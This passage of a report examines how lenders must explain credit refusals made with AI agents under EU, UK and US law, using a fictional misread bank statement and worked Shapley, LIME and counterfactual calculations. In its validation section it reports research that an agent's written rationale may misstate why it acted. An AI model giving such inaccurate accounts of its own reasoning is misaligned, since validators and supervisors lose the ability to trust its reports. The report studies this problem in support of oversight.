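For ordinary consumer loans, Górski is probably right in most cases, because a lender that has explained the assessment and its effect on the decision has little left to add. It may have slightly more to explain if it refused for a reason unrelated to creditworthiness. But his conclusion is too broad for credit scoring as a whole. If a loan officer uses an agent's output to refuse a mortgage, or a business loan to a sole trader, the directive does not apply, and the GDPR right may not apply either because a person took part.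 The same is true when an underwriter declines life insurance on an agent's advice. Article 86 matters most in such cases. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an article arguing that the Article 86 right "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent, which is fair when no person takes part in the decision.

#### Intermediate steps as "main elements"

The Act does not define "main elements", so it is unclear how much of an agent's reasoning path they include. One could argue that they cover only the factors behind the final decision, such as the debt ratio and the missed payment, and not how the agent arrived at them. The word "main" supports this reading, and so does the CJEU's ruling under the GDPR that a description of every step does not count as an explanation.

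On the other hand, the harm occurred at an intermediate step, and a customer cannot understand "the role of the AI system" without knowing that the system read the statement and classified the debit. A workable compromise would be for the bank to report any finding that could have changed the outcome, along with its source, but not operations such as opening a file, calling a tool or retrying a search. "We recorded a missed payment from your March bank statement" would meet that standard and let the applicant spot the mistake. This compromise is an inference from the purpose of the right, and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

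#### Whether the right already applies

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, but the delay may not cover Article 86. The amended timetable, available as Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, also mention only those three sections. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 86, but it predates the amendments. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns companies against assuming that everything has been postponed.

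A lender could still resist a request for an explanation today because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies them as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The lender could also point to the grace period for older systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 111(2) exempted operators of older high-risk systems, including deployers, from everything in the Act except its prohibitions until the system's design changed significantly. If the grace period still has that scope, no lender now using an agent would owe an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

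However, the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were missing and authorities were unprepared, and a bank can tell someone why it refused them a mortgage without waiting for either. The wording of the timetable suggests that Article 86 applies now, but the grace period makes that far from certain.

Article 26(11), by contrast, is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so its start date has clearly moved to December 2027. Under this provision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*), deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty applies without a request and whatever the outcome, so successful applicants must be told too. But the lender has to disclose only that it uses such a system. If Article 86 is already in force, some customers currently have a right to an explanation of the AI's role but no right under the Act to be told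 that AI was involved. They include mortgage applicants when an employee makes the final decision.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Lenders may now make solely automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Their safeguards for significant decisions must include telling customers about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

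The new rules define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". When firms judge whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can add detail through regulations. The definition puts into statute much of what the European guidelines recommend, but it doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated when a loan officer reads an agent's memo and nearly always follows it.

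The duty to provide "information about" a decision is also vague, because it does not expressly include the reasons. The UK's version of Article 15 still lets applicants request meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting that phrase, but the judgment does not bind them because the CJEU gave it after Brexit. If an employee is meaningfully involved in the decision, the applicant loses these safeguards and has no equivalent of Article 18(8), because the UK has not adopted the new Consumer Credit Directive.

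### Specific reasons in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms, whether a person, a scorecard or an agent made the decision. The lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them.

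Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse credit decision, and expressly states that failing to achieve a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. A lender that gave only the reason "Your score was 560 and we require 620" would therefore break US law. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows lenders to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

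The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. Under Circular 2022-03, a lender may not use a model for a decision if the lender cannot state specific and accurate reasons for that decision, and the model's complexity is no excuse. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders against choosing the nearest item on its sample checklist when that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

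CFPB circulars are guidance and can change with the agency's leadership. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check a circular's current status before citing it. A circular's withdrawal would make little practical difference to adverse action notices, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the official commentary.

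The 2026 revision of Regulation B began as a CFPB proposal in November 2025. The proposal covered disparate impact (liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the content of adverse action notices. A lender may therefore face less risk under this Act if its agent misreads one group's statements more often than another's, but it must still give each refused applicant the reasons.

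The US rules also protect companies. A small business that an agent turns down can get specific reasons, although the procedure is looser for businesses with revenues above $1 million. In the EU, companies have none of the rights described above.

### What the fictional applicant would learn

Suppose that the fictional loan was an ordinary consumer loan and that no employee took part in the refusal. In the EU, the first letter could be as short as this:

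> We have refused your application. We used an automated system to assess your creditworthiness. You can call us or write to the address below to ask a member of our staff to explain the assessment, consider your comments and review the decision.

If the applicant asked for an explanation, the bank would have to go further. A reply along these lines should satisfy both the Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR:

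> Our system read your bank statements and recorded high debts relative to your income, a short account history and a missed payment in March. It used these entries to calculate a score of 560. We refuse applications that score below 620. Without the missed payment, your score would have been [figure].

The last sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which the CJEU treated as one possible way to comply. The bank would have to rerun the scoring model to fill in the figure.

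A UK letter would likewise disclose the automated decision and explain how to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Whether it must also mention the missed payment depends on how courts and the regulator read "information about" the decision, so a cautious bank would include it.

In the US, the notice would look like this:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are your debt relative to your income, the length of your account history and a missed payment.

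The bank would add a statement about the ban on discrimination in lending and the name of the federal agency that supervises the bank. If the bank had used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require further disclosures, including the name of the agency that supplied the report.

| Question | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the bank give its reasons without a request? | No | Unclear | Yes, or offer them on request |
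| Must it disclose the automated processing? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the applicant find out which payment the bank counted as missed? | Yes, by requesting the data | Yes, by requesting the data | Not under Regulation B |
| Can the applicant demand a review by a person? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What changes if an employee is meaningfully involved? | The consumer credit rights remain | The automated-decision safeguards no longer apply | Nothing |

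The US applicant is the most likely to see the words "missed payment" and realise that something is wrong, but has no right under Regulation B to make the bank reconsider. The US notice would also be accurate in the sense that Regulation B requires, because the bank did count a missed payment against the applicant, even though the payment was never missed. The EU applicant can insist on a review, but may have to ask before learning that there is anything to correct.

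## What the firm, its validators and its supervisors must be able to understand

A bank can explain a refusal to an applicant only if someone at the bank can find out what happened. The loan officers who use the agent, the validators who test it and the supervisors who inspect the bank all need to know. In the EU, the AI Act sets a minimum for what users must be able to understand. What validators must establish depends mostly on supervisory guidance, much of which regulators wrote for more predictable systems.

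### Instructions for use under Article 13

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* notes, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The provider must also supply instructions for use, which cover:

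- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and its limitations;
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, any features that help to explain its output;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
- changes that the provider planned in advance, and necessary maintenance, including software updates;
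- the measures that allow people to oversee it.

Interpreting an output is less demanding than understanding how the system produced it. A loan officer can interpret a score of 560 by knowing what it predicts, how often such predictions are wrong and where the pass mark is, without knowing the model's internal calculations. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the amended text with a summary that uses "understand" rather than "interpret", but only the article itself is binding.

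A provider could also rely on the words "where applicable" to argue that its system has no features that explain the output, so the instructions have nothing to describe. This defence would be weak if nobody could interpret the output without such features, because the general duty in Article 13(1) has no similar qualification. aai-institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explanation techniques as a way to meet both the general duty and several of the specific ones.

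The most useful instruction for the fictional lending agent might have been a warning about reversed direct debits. If the provider's tests had shown that the agent sometimes recorded these as missed payments, the instructions would have had to include this limitation. A loan officer who had read them would have known to open the bank statement whenever a missed payment counted against an applicant.

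### When a vendor controls the model

Many banks rent the language model inside their agent from a technology company, which discloses little about how the model works and can update it without the bank's involvement. If a bank buys a finished lending agent, the agent's vendor is normally the provider and must write the instructions. If a bank builds its own agent on a rented model, the bank is the provider and must write instructions for its staff about a component it cannot inspect.

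Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the firms that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models. This documentation describes the model in general terms, so it would not explain why the model read a particular debit as a missed payment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also gives banks rights of access and audit when a technology supplier supports a critical function, but an auditor with full access to a language model's parameters would find billions of numbers and no readable account of a credit decision.

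Banks may do better to design the agent so that staff can interpret its output without seeing inside the model. Article 13 applies to the whole system, and the language model is only one part of it. A bank could use the model only to extract entries from bank statements, have it cite the line behind each entry, and calculate the score from a table of points. Staff could then catch a misread debit by checking the cited line, even if they didn't know why the model had misread it. This reading of Article 13 is an inference from its wording. The approach also works less well the more judgement the bank delegates to the language model.

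Updates are a harder problem because the instructions must cover them, yet a bank can describe only the updates its vendor announces. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, warns that a firm may not be running the version it validated. Vendors' statements can also be wrong. One study in the survey tested six models of the 2026 generation and found that their knowledge ended three to six months earlier than the vendors stated.

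Han (2026) argues in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that it is not enough for a bank to have its vendor keep a fixed version of a hosted model available, because that version does not preserve everything else that shaped a decision, such as the vendor's surrounding software and the answers that outside tools returned on the day. In Han's experiment on real credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of a credit model moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to carry it across the approval threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original refusal, and that model's explanation did not account for it.

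The example of one applicant close to the threshold shows that a bank can lose the ability to explain an old decision without anyone having made a mistake, though not how often this would happen. If the applicant requests an explanation six months later, the bank needs the model that made the decision or a sufficient record of it.

Han calls the shortfall a "verifiability gap". In simplified notation, it is

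G = max(0, R − V),

where R is the amount of verification that a decision requires and V is the amount that the surviving evidence can provide. R rises with the agent's authority, from assisting an employee, through recommending a decision and acting with approval, to acting alone. V falls as vendors replace models and evidence disappears. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is more useful for organising the argument than for measuring anything. It does, however, show why an agent that a bank can safely use to summarise loan files may be unsuitable for refusing loans, even if nothing in its software has changed.

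Han proposes that firms should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, the arrangement of its components or the retained evidence changes materially. Under existing guidance on conventional models, validators should already review a model again after a material change. For agents, the vendor may decide when such changes happen.

### What existing banking rules cover

The AI Act spares banks from duplicating some of the work they already do under EU financial law. Under the Act's original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a bank that provides a high-risk system can meet most of the duty to run a quality management system (the written policies and procedures that keep the AI system compliant) by following the internal governance rules in financial law. A bank that deploys a high-risk system can meet its monitoring duty in the same way. Banks may also keep the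 required technical documentation and logs among the records they already hold under financial law.

The shortcut for quality management does not cover managing the system's risks, monitoring it after release or reporting serious incidents. Banks may combine their work on AI risk with their existing risk procedures, but they still have to do it. Article 13 has no such shortcut, so a bank's ordinary governance documents cannot replace instructions for use.

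In November 2025, the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common rules and guidelines for national bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law, focusing on systems that assess creditworthiness. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but expected that banks would need some effort to integrate the two sets of rules.

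Even if banking rules and the AI Act do not contradict each other, a bank can comply with one and not the other. Banking rules mainly protect the bank's solvency and its depositors, while the AI Act also protects the people whom a system assesses. When an agent wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the bank loses a little interest income, which would barely register in its measures of credit risk, but the applicant may lose a car or a home. A bank that relies on its existing risk procedures therefore has to extend them to cover harm to the people it assesses.

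### How validators test a model

Model risk management is the validation, monitoring and audit that financial firms use to control the models they rely on. SR 11-7, guidance the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, shaped this practice in the US and well beyond. It expected validators to examine three things.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense. For a conventional scoring model, a validator reads the formula, checks that each input is plausibly related to repayment and looks for unjustified assumptions. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as intended when customers or the economy change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with actual results, such as the share of borrowers in each score band who defaulted.

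Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this tradition and other rules on algorithms, and argue that agents break all of them.

The logic behind a decision is supposed to be written down so that a validator can inspect it. An agent based on a language model supplies a written rationale, but the rationale may misstate why the agent acted or which inputs mattered. A validator who relied on these rationales to assess conceptual soundness would be assessing what the agent wrote rather than how it made decisions. Ren and colleagues propose that each stage of an investment process should pass review only if there is at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control, such as a rerun of the decision or a broker's records.

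Firms also assume that their books, which they reconcile daily, show the full state of the system. But agents may keep a separate memory that influences later decisions. In Ren and colleagues' fictional example, a trading agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares two days later and more two days after that. A record of its orders would show what it bought, but not the false belief behind the purchases. Similarly, a lending agent that stored the missed payment might count the same error against the applicant when they next applied for a credit card.

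Finally, a validated model should give the same result for the same inputs until the firm deliberately changes it. Agents do not do this reliably, and a bank that runs the same mortgage application through an agent twice may get two different decisions. A single successful test therefore proves little. Validators can run each case many times and measure how often the result changes, but they must then decide how much variation is acceptable in a mortgage decision.

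Outcomes analysis is also weaker when the agent contains a language model, because validators usually test a model on historical data, and the language model's training data may include accounts of what happened next. One study that Ren and colleagues review found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents (their returns relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62% when the test period moved past the end of the model's training data. In another, instructing a model to ignore later knowledge did not help. But the effect depends on the task, and a third study found only a modest bias in predictions of next-day returns from news.

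Nobody appears to have measured this effect for lending agents in the studies that Ren and colleagues cover. A language model's training data includes the recessions and interest rate rises that caused many borrowers to default, even though it probably does not include whether a particular applicant repaid a car loan. A validator can avoid the problem by testing on applications made after the training data ends, but must then wait months or years to see who repays.

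### Guidance in four countries

In April 2026, the US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance from which much of the world learned to validate models, with SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. According to Ren and colleagues, it describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and excludes both from its scope. The United States therefore has no model risk guidance designed for agents.

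The exclusion does not exempt agents from other laws. A US lender must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, whatever software it uses. But in the fictional lending system, the exclusion leaves the component that failed outside the guidance. Validators can follow SR 26-2 for the scoring model, a conventional model that correctly calculated 560, but the bank has to work out for itself how thoroughly to validate the agent that misread the bank statement.

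Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, expressly includes methods based on AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. It does not depend on a separate regime for agents, and a language model that turns bank statements into inputs for a credit decision seems to fall within the definition.

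The UK's guidance predates the spread of agents but is broad enough to cover many of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so a smaller lender without that permission is not covered, even if it lets an agent refuse loans. For the banks it does cover, it applies to all models, including those for lending. A model's output can be qualitative, so an agent's written credit memo might count. The authority also suggests that banks consider explainability when they rate a model's complexity, which affects how closely validators examine it.

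Singapore's approach is the most explicit. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions that specifically cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and maintain controls throughout a system's life, including on explainability. They would have a year to comply after the authority issues the final guidelines.

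All four texts are supervisory guidance or proposals for it, so breaching them does not automatically break the law. Supervisors can still criticise a bank that ignores their guidance and require it to improve its controls. For trading, Ren and colleagues cite a briefing in which the European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and extends its expectations on explainability to AI.

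### The Financial Stability Board on explainability

The eighth of the Financial Stability Board's 12 voluntary practices covers explainability and transparency. Firms should understand how explainable each of their systems is, adopt more explainable ones where appropriate and feasible, or consider other controls. DIGIT reports that the final version of October 2026 keeps this approach. The details that follow come from the June consultation text.

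The board treats explainability as a means for firms to assign responsibility, assess conceptual soundness and comply with the law. How much explainability firms need depends on the system's autonomy and the harm it could do. In some fraud detection, firms may reasonably accept a less explainable model because it catches more fraud. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting may call for greater explainability because they can seriously affect customers.

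Firms should first consider whether they need a complex model. If a simpler one performs about as well, the board favours it, because poor explainability adds uncertainty about what the model is doing. In one of the board's case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing conventional model. The new model was not consistently better in tests, its training data did not represent the data it would have to process, and it was harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

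Where a complex model is worth using, firms can apply explanation methods after it has produced its output. Correlated inputs can distort the results of these methods, and some methods rely on a second model to explain the first, which can introduce further error. The board therefore recommends combining methods rather than relying on any one of them.

For an agent, a global explanation sets out the sequences of steps it usually takes to reach a decision. A validator might learn from it that a lending agent occasionally calls the scoring model without first reading the bank statements. Local explanations are harder to produce because, even with a record of every step, it is difficult to find the one that caused a failure. On a benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures involving several agents, but the decisive step in only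 14.2%.

The final guidance added a warning that applies to both kinds of explanation. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and told them instead to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans". A validator who reads an agent's fluent account of its work should therefore be slow to assume that it describes reasoning like an employee's.

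### Controls for systems that firms cannot fully explain

The Financial Stability Board lists six types of compensating control for systems with limited explainability. The examples below, which are not the Board's, show how a bank might apply them to a lending agent.

| Control | Possible use with the fictional lending agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | The agent may approve loans but must pass every proposed refusal to an employee |
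| Comparison with another system | A second program reads the same statements, and the bank investigates any disagreement |
| Sensitivity and stress testing | Testers change the wording and layout of reversed debits to see whether the agent still recognises them |
| Stronger data governance | The bank checks each recorded missed payment against its own payment records |
| More extensive validation | Validators test the agent on thousands of statements for which they know the correct entries |
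| More human oversight | Employees examine a larger share of the agent's output after launch |

Several of these controls could have caught the misread debit, though none would show why the agent misread it. The check against payment records is probably the most reliable, but it works only if the applicant's account is with the same bank or the bank can get equivalent records from another one.

Comparison with a second system may offer less protection than it appears to, because two systems that use the same language model may make the same mistake. The board therefore considers comparison most helpful when the second system uses different data or a different method. For example, a simple rule that matched each debit with any later credit of the same amount would interpret bank statements more crudely than a language model, but it would be a better check than a second system using the same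 model.

If controls cannot bring the risk within the limits the firm has set, the board suggests using a more explainable system or one without AI, even if it performs worse. This suggestion is significant because the document is voluntary and otherwise leaves firms a great deal of discretion.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

Given some of these controls, there is a good case that a firm could do without explanations if it tested outcomes well enough. A test on thousands of statements gives an error rate that anyone can check, whereas an explanation may be plausible but false. Employees cannot always explain their own decisions accurately either, and banks have let them make loans for centuries. If the less explainable agent makes fewer mistakes, a firm that insists on the more explainable one will wrongly refuse more people in order to give applicants better explanations.

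This argument is convincing for some uses. A bank that uses an agent to rank fraud alerts for its analysts can count the frauds the agent finds and the false alarms it raises. The analysts investigate each alert before acting and can judge the evidence themselves.

The argument is much weaker in lending, partly because a bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but does not usually learn whether the people it refused would have done so. The fictional applicant would therefore never appear in the bank's data as an error. If the agent wrongly refused every applicant with a reversed debit, the default rate on the bank's loans might not change.

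Testers can get round this by checking the agent's intermediate steps, for example by comparing the entries it extracted with the original statements. The Financial Stability Board similarly says that the performance of agents in general depends on whether their actions were appropriate as well as on whether they reached the goal, and it calls measuring this an active area of research. A written credit memo may have no single correct answer to test against, so firms need experts to judge it. Testing of this kind requires much of the same information about the agent's steps as an explanation would.

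Consistency can also mislead a tester. In another of Han's studies on credit applications, a system reproduced its decisions perfectly but could no longer distinguish between applicants. A bank that checked only whether the system repeated its decisions would have found no fault with it.

A firm owes a refused customer a reason, which it cannot get from an error rate. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 sets of bank statements a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred. A validator might reasonably approve it, particularly if employees make more mistakes. But 500 applicants would have a false entry on their record, and knowing that the system is 99% accurate would not help any of them find it. Han makes the same point about audits, arguing that a system can be fair and robust across a whole loan portfolio while the bank still cannot substantiate one particular refusal.

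Where the law entitles customers to specific reasons, as it does in the EU and the US, testing can therefore supplement an explanation but cannot replace it. A bank might still use a model whose internal workings nobody understands, provided it can establish which facts and rules produced each decision. Testing can more readily replace explanation where no customer has such a right, including in most trading for the firm's own account.

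### What supervisors can see for themselves

Project Noor, the planned tool for examining banks' models directly, would make supervisors less dependent on banks' own descriptions of those models. It would combine explanation methods with risk analysis so that supervisors could check a bank's claims about transparency and test a model's robustness while keeping the data private. The partners will first try the methods in a controlled setting. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board described the prototype as future work and reported no results.

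The published description covers models but does not mention agents. Applied to the scoring model in the fictional case, such a tool would show that a missed payment had lowered the score, and by roughly how much. The supervisor would have to check the agent's earlier steps and the bank statement to discover that the applicant had not missed a payment.

Supervisors can find little research to help them with those earlier steps. Ren and colleagues found that almost none of the literature on trading agents deals with audit, incident review or supervisory examination. They leave open how a supervisor could examine many agents at once without relying on what any one agent reports about itself.

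## Calculating the reasons for a credit decision

A bank that knows which facts went into a score still has to work out which ones to give the applicant as reasons. It can use a model simple enough for people to read the reasons directly from it, or it can run a separate calculation after scoring. That calculation may be a factor attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. The fictional refusal is small enough to work through by hand.

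### Models that people can read

A model is inherently interpretable if people can see from its structure how it calculates a score. The oldest example in lending is the table of points. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A small decision tree reaches its result through a short series of yes-or-no tests.

The explainable boosting machine is a newer and more flexible type. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its training algorithm, which takes the inputs in turn, over up to ten thousand rounds, and each time fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors. It then merges each input's trees into a single curve. An analyst can plot the curve for debt to see how much each level of debt adds to the risk. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

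Suppose that the fictional bank's scoring model is of this readable kind. D stands for a high debt ratio, H for a short account history and M for a missed payment. Each equals 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is not:

score = 700 − 40D − 10H − 50M − 10DH − 30DM

The last two terms are interactions. High debts and a missed payment together lower the score by 30 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and high debts and a short history together lower it by an extra 10 points. The formula gives eight possible scores.

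| Facts present | Score | Outcome (pass mark 620) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | Approved |
| H | 690 | Approved |
| D | 660 | Approved |
| M | 650 | Approved |
| D and H | 640 | Approved |
| H and M | 640 | Approved |
| D and M | 580 | Refused |
| D, H and M | 560 | Refused |

A missed payment lowers the score by 50 points if the applicant has low debts and by 80 if they have high debts. The extra 30 points come from the combination, so even the full formula doesn't determine how many points to attribute to the missed payment. Someone has to decide how to divide those 30 points between the missed payment and the high debts.

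### Shapley values

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In a credit decision, the players are the facts about the applicant. The calculation starts from the baseline of 700, adds the facts one at a time and measures how far the score falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order, so the rule averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

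| Order in which the facts enter | D | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, H, M | −40 | −20 | −80 |
| D, M, H | −40 | −20 | −80 |
| H, D, M | −50 | −10 | −80 |
| H, M, D | −80 | −10 | −50 |
| M, D, H | −70 | −20 | −50 |
| M, H, D | −80 | −10 | −50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −60 | −15 | −65 |

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

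φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the high debt ratio, the sum is

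⅓ × (−40) + ⅙ × (−50) + ⅙ × (−70) + ⅓ × (−80) = −60.

The three Shapley values add up to −140, the difference between 700 and 560. This makes them attractive for explaining a score, since they account for every point of the difference exactly once.

A simpler method removes one fact at a time from the actual case. The score rises from 560 to 640 without D, to 580 without H and to 640 without M, so the method assigns −80 to D, −20 to H and −80 to M. These add up to −180 because the method counts each interaction in full for both of the facts involved. It also ranks the missed payment and the debts equally, whereas Shapley values rank the missed payment higher.

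### SHAP and LIME

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. SHAP, the most common family of attribution methods in credit, makes the calculation manageable. Its general-purpose versions estimate the values from a sample of those combinations. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from a background set of other applicants.

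LIME instead fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single applicant. It generates variations on the applicant's data, scores each of them with the complex model and gives more weight to the variations that are closest to the original. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, state the method as a search for the simple model g that minimises

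Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²).

In this expression, x is the applicant, z is a variation, f is the complex model, and g is the simple model whose coefficients are the explanation. The penalty Ω keeps g simple. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

That choice can change the answer. Suppose the analyst uses all eight combinations in the fictional case as variations and sets no penalty. If σ is so large that they all count about equally, LIME gives coefficients of −60 for D, −15 for H and −65 for M, which for this model match the Shapley values. If each changed fact divides a variation's weight by four, the coefficients are −72, −18 and −74. As σ shrinks further, they approach −80, −20 and −80, the result of removing one fact at a time. All three sets of coefficients describe the same model correctly, but over neighbourhoods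 of different sizes.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline of 700 is the score of an applicant with low debts, a long history and no missed payments. The bank could reasonably compare the refused applicant with someone who only just passed instead. If that person has high debts and a short history but no missed payment, they score 640. The Shapley formula assigns the whole 80-point difference to the missed payment and nothing to the other two facts, which both applicants share. But another applicant with 640 points might have a short history and a missed payment but low debts. Against that baseline, the formula assigns all 80 points to high debt and none to the missed payment.

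The sole reason for the refusal has changed completely, even though the bank's model, data and formula are the same. SHAP usually averages over many background applicants, so the result is rarely this extreme, but the composition of the background set still affects it. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of what the calculation measures, not merely as a technical setting. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

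### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led to a different decision, without dividing the points among the factors. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) gives the example of telling a borrower that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. In the fictional case, removing either the high debt ratio or the missed payment would have raised the score to 640 and secured approval. Removing the short history would have raised it only to 580. The bank can now enter 640 in its letter to the EU applicant, which left blank the score the applicant would have had without the missed payment.

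Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model again with the changed values. But a refusal often has several counterfactuals, and the bank has to choose which to send. The applicant needs to know about the debt to see what to change before applying again, and about the missed payment to dispute it. If the bank left out the missed payment because nobody can undo one, the applicant would not find out about the false entry. The short credit history has a Shapley value of −15, so it might be listed as a reason even though a longer history alone would not have changed the decision.

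Counterfactuals also need a baseline. "Lower debts" must mean a specific level of debt, and a real model could show how much the applicant would have had to repay for a different decision.

### What the scoring model cannot reveal

All these methods correctly show that the score relied on a missed payment, but none shows that the agent misread the bank statement. Without that error, only the high debts and short history would lower the score, which would be 640, and the loan would pass.

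Even after finding the error, the bank can misread the calculation. An employee who took the Shapley value of −65 as the effect of the missed payment would expect a corrected score of 625, but the corrected score is 640. The difference is harmless if the pass mark is 620, but if it is 630, the employee would wrongly conclude that the error had not affected the outcome. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns against this kind of reading. Some intuitive interpretations of a SHAP value hold only for additive models, in which no input changes the effect of another, and the fictional model is not additive. The reliable way to find the effect of a correction is to correct the entry and score the applicant again.

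Real credit data can hide a cause in a similar way. Pratama and Tseng trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. A record of past default was among the strongest factors in a simple logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of 17 in their complex model. The complex model relied instead on the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflected past defaults. A refusal letter based on the SHAP ranking would probably mention the grade but not the defaults behind it.

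### How often the methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP and LIME on their complex model, using 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten factors, but only one of their top three. LIME's top factor, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation among the eight shared factors was 0.43, where 1 means an identical order. With so few factors, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The different samples of applicants may explain some of the disagreement.

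On German Credit, a much smaller public dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten factors with several versions of SHAP. The methods thus agree on many of the factors but less on their order. The order determines which reasons a customer sees, since a US notice seldom gives more than four.

SHAP can also identify different main factors when it is run again for the same person. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on the same model and the same person, usually with a new background sample of 100 people each time, and compared every pair of runs. They counted a change in the top three factors only if it exceeded a reference level derived from randomly perturbed rankings. Changes exceeded that level in up to 49% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, and in up to 28% on German Credit.

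These results, both from a neural network, are the worst among the five types of model tested. The network's leading factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, while on German Credit the same factor ranked first in about 96% of runs. Explanations could vary even when the prediction was confident. For one confident refusal, two runs produced top-three lists with no factors in common.

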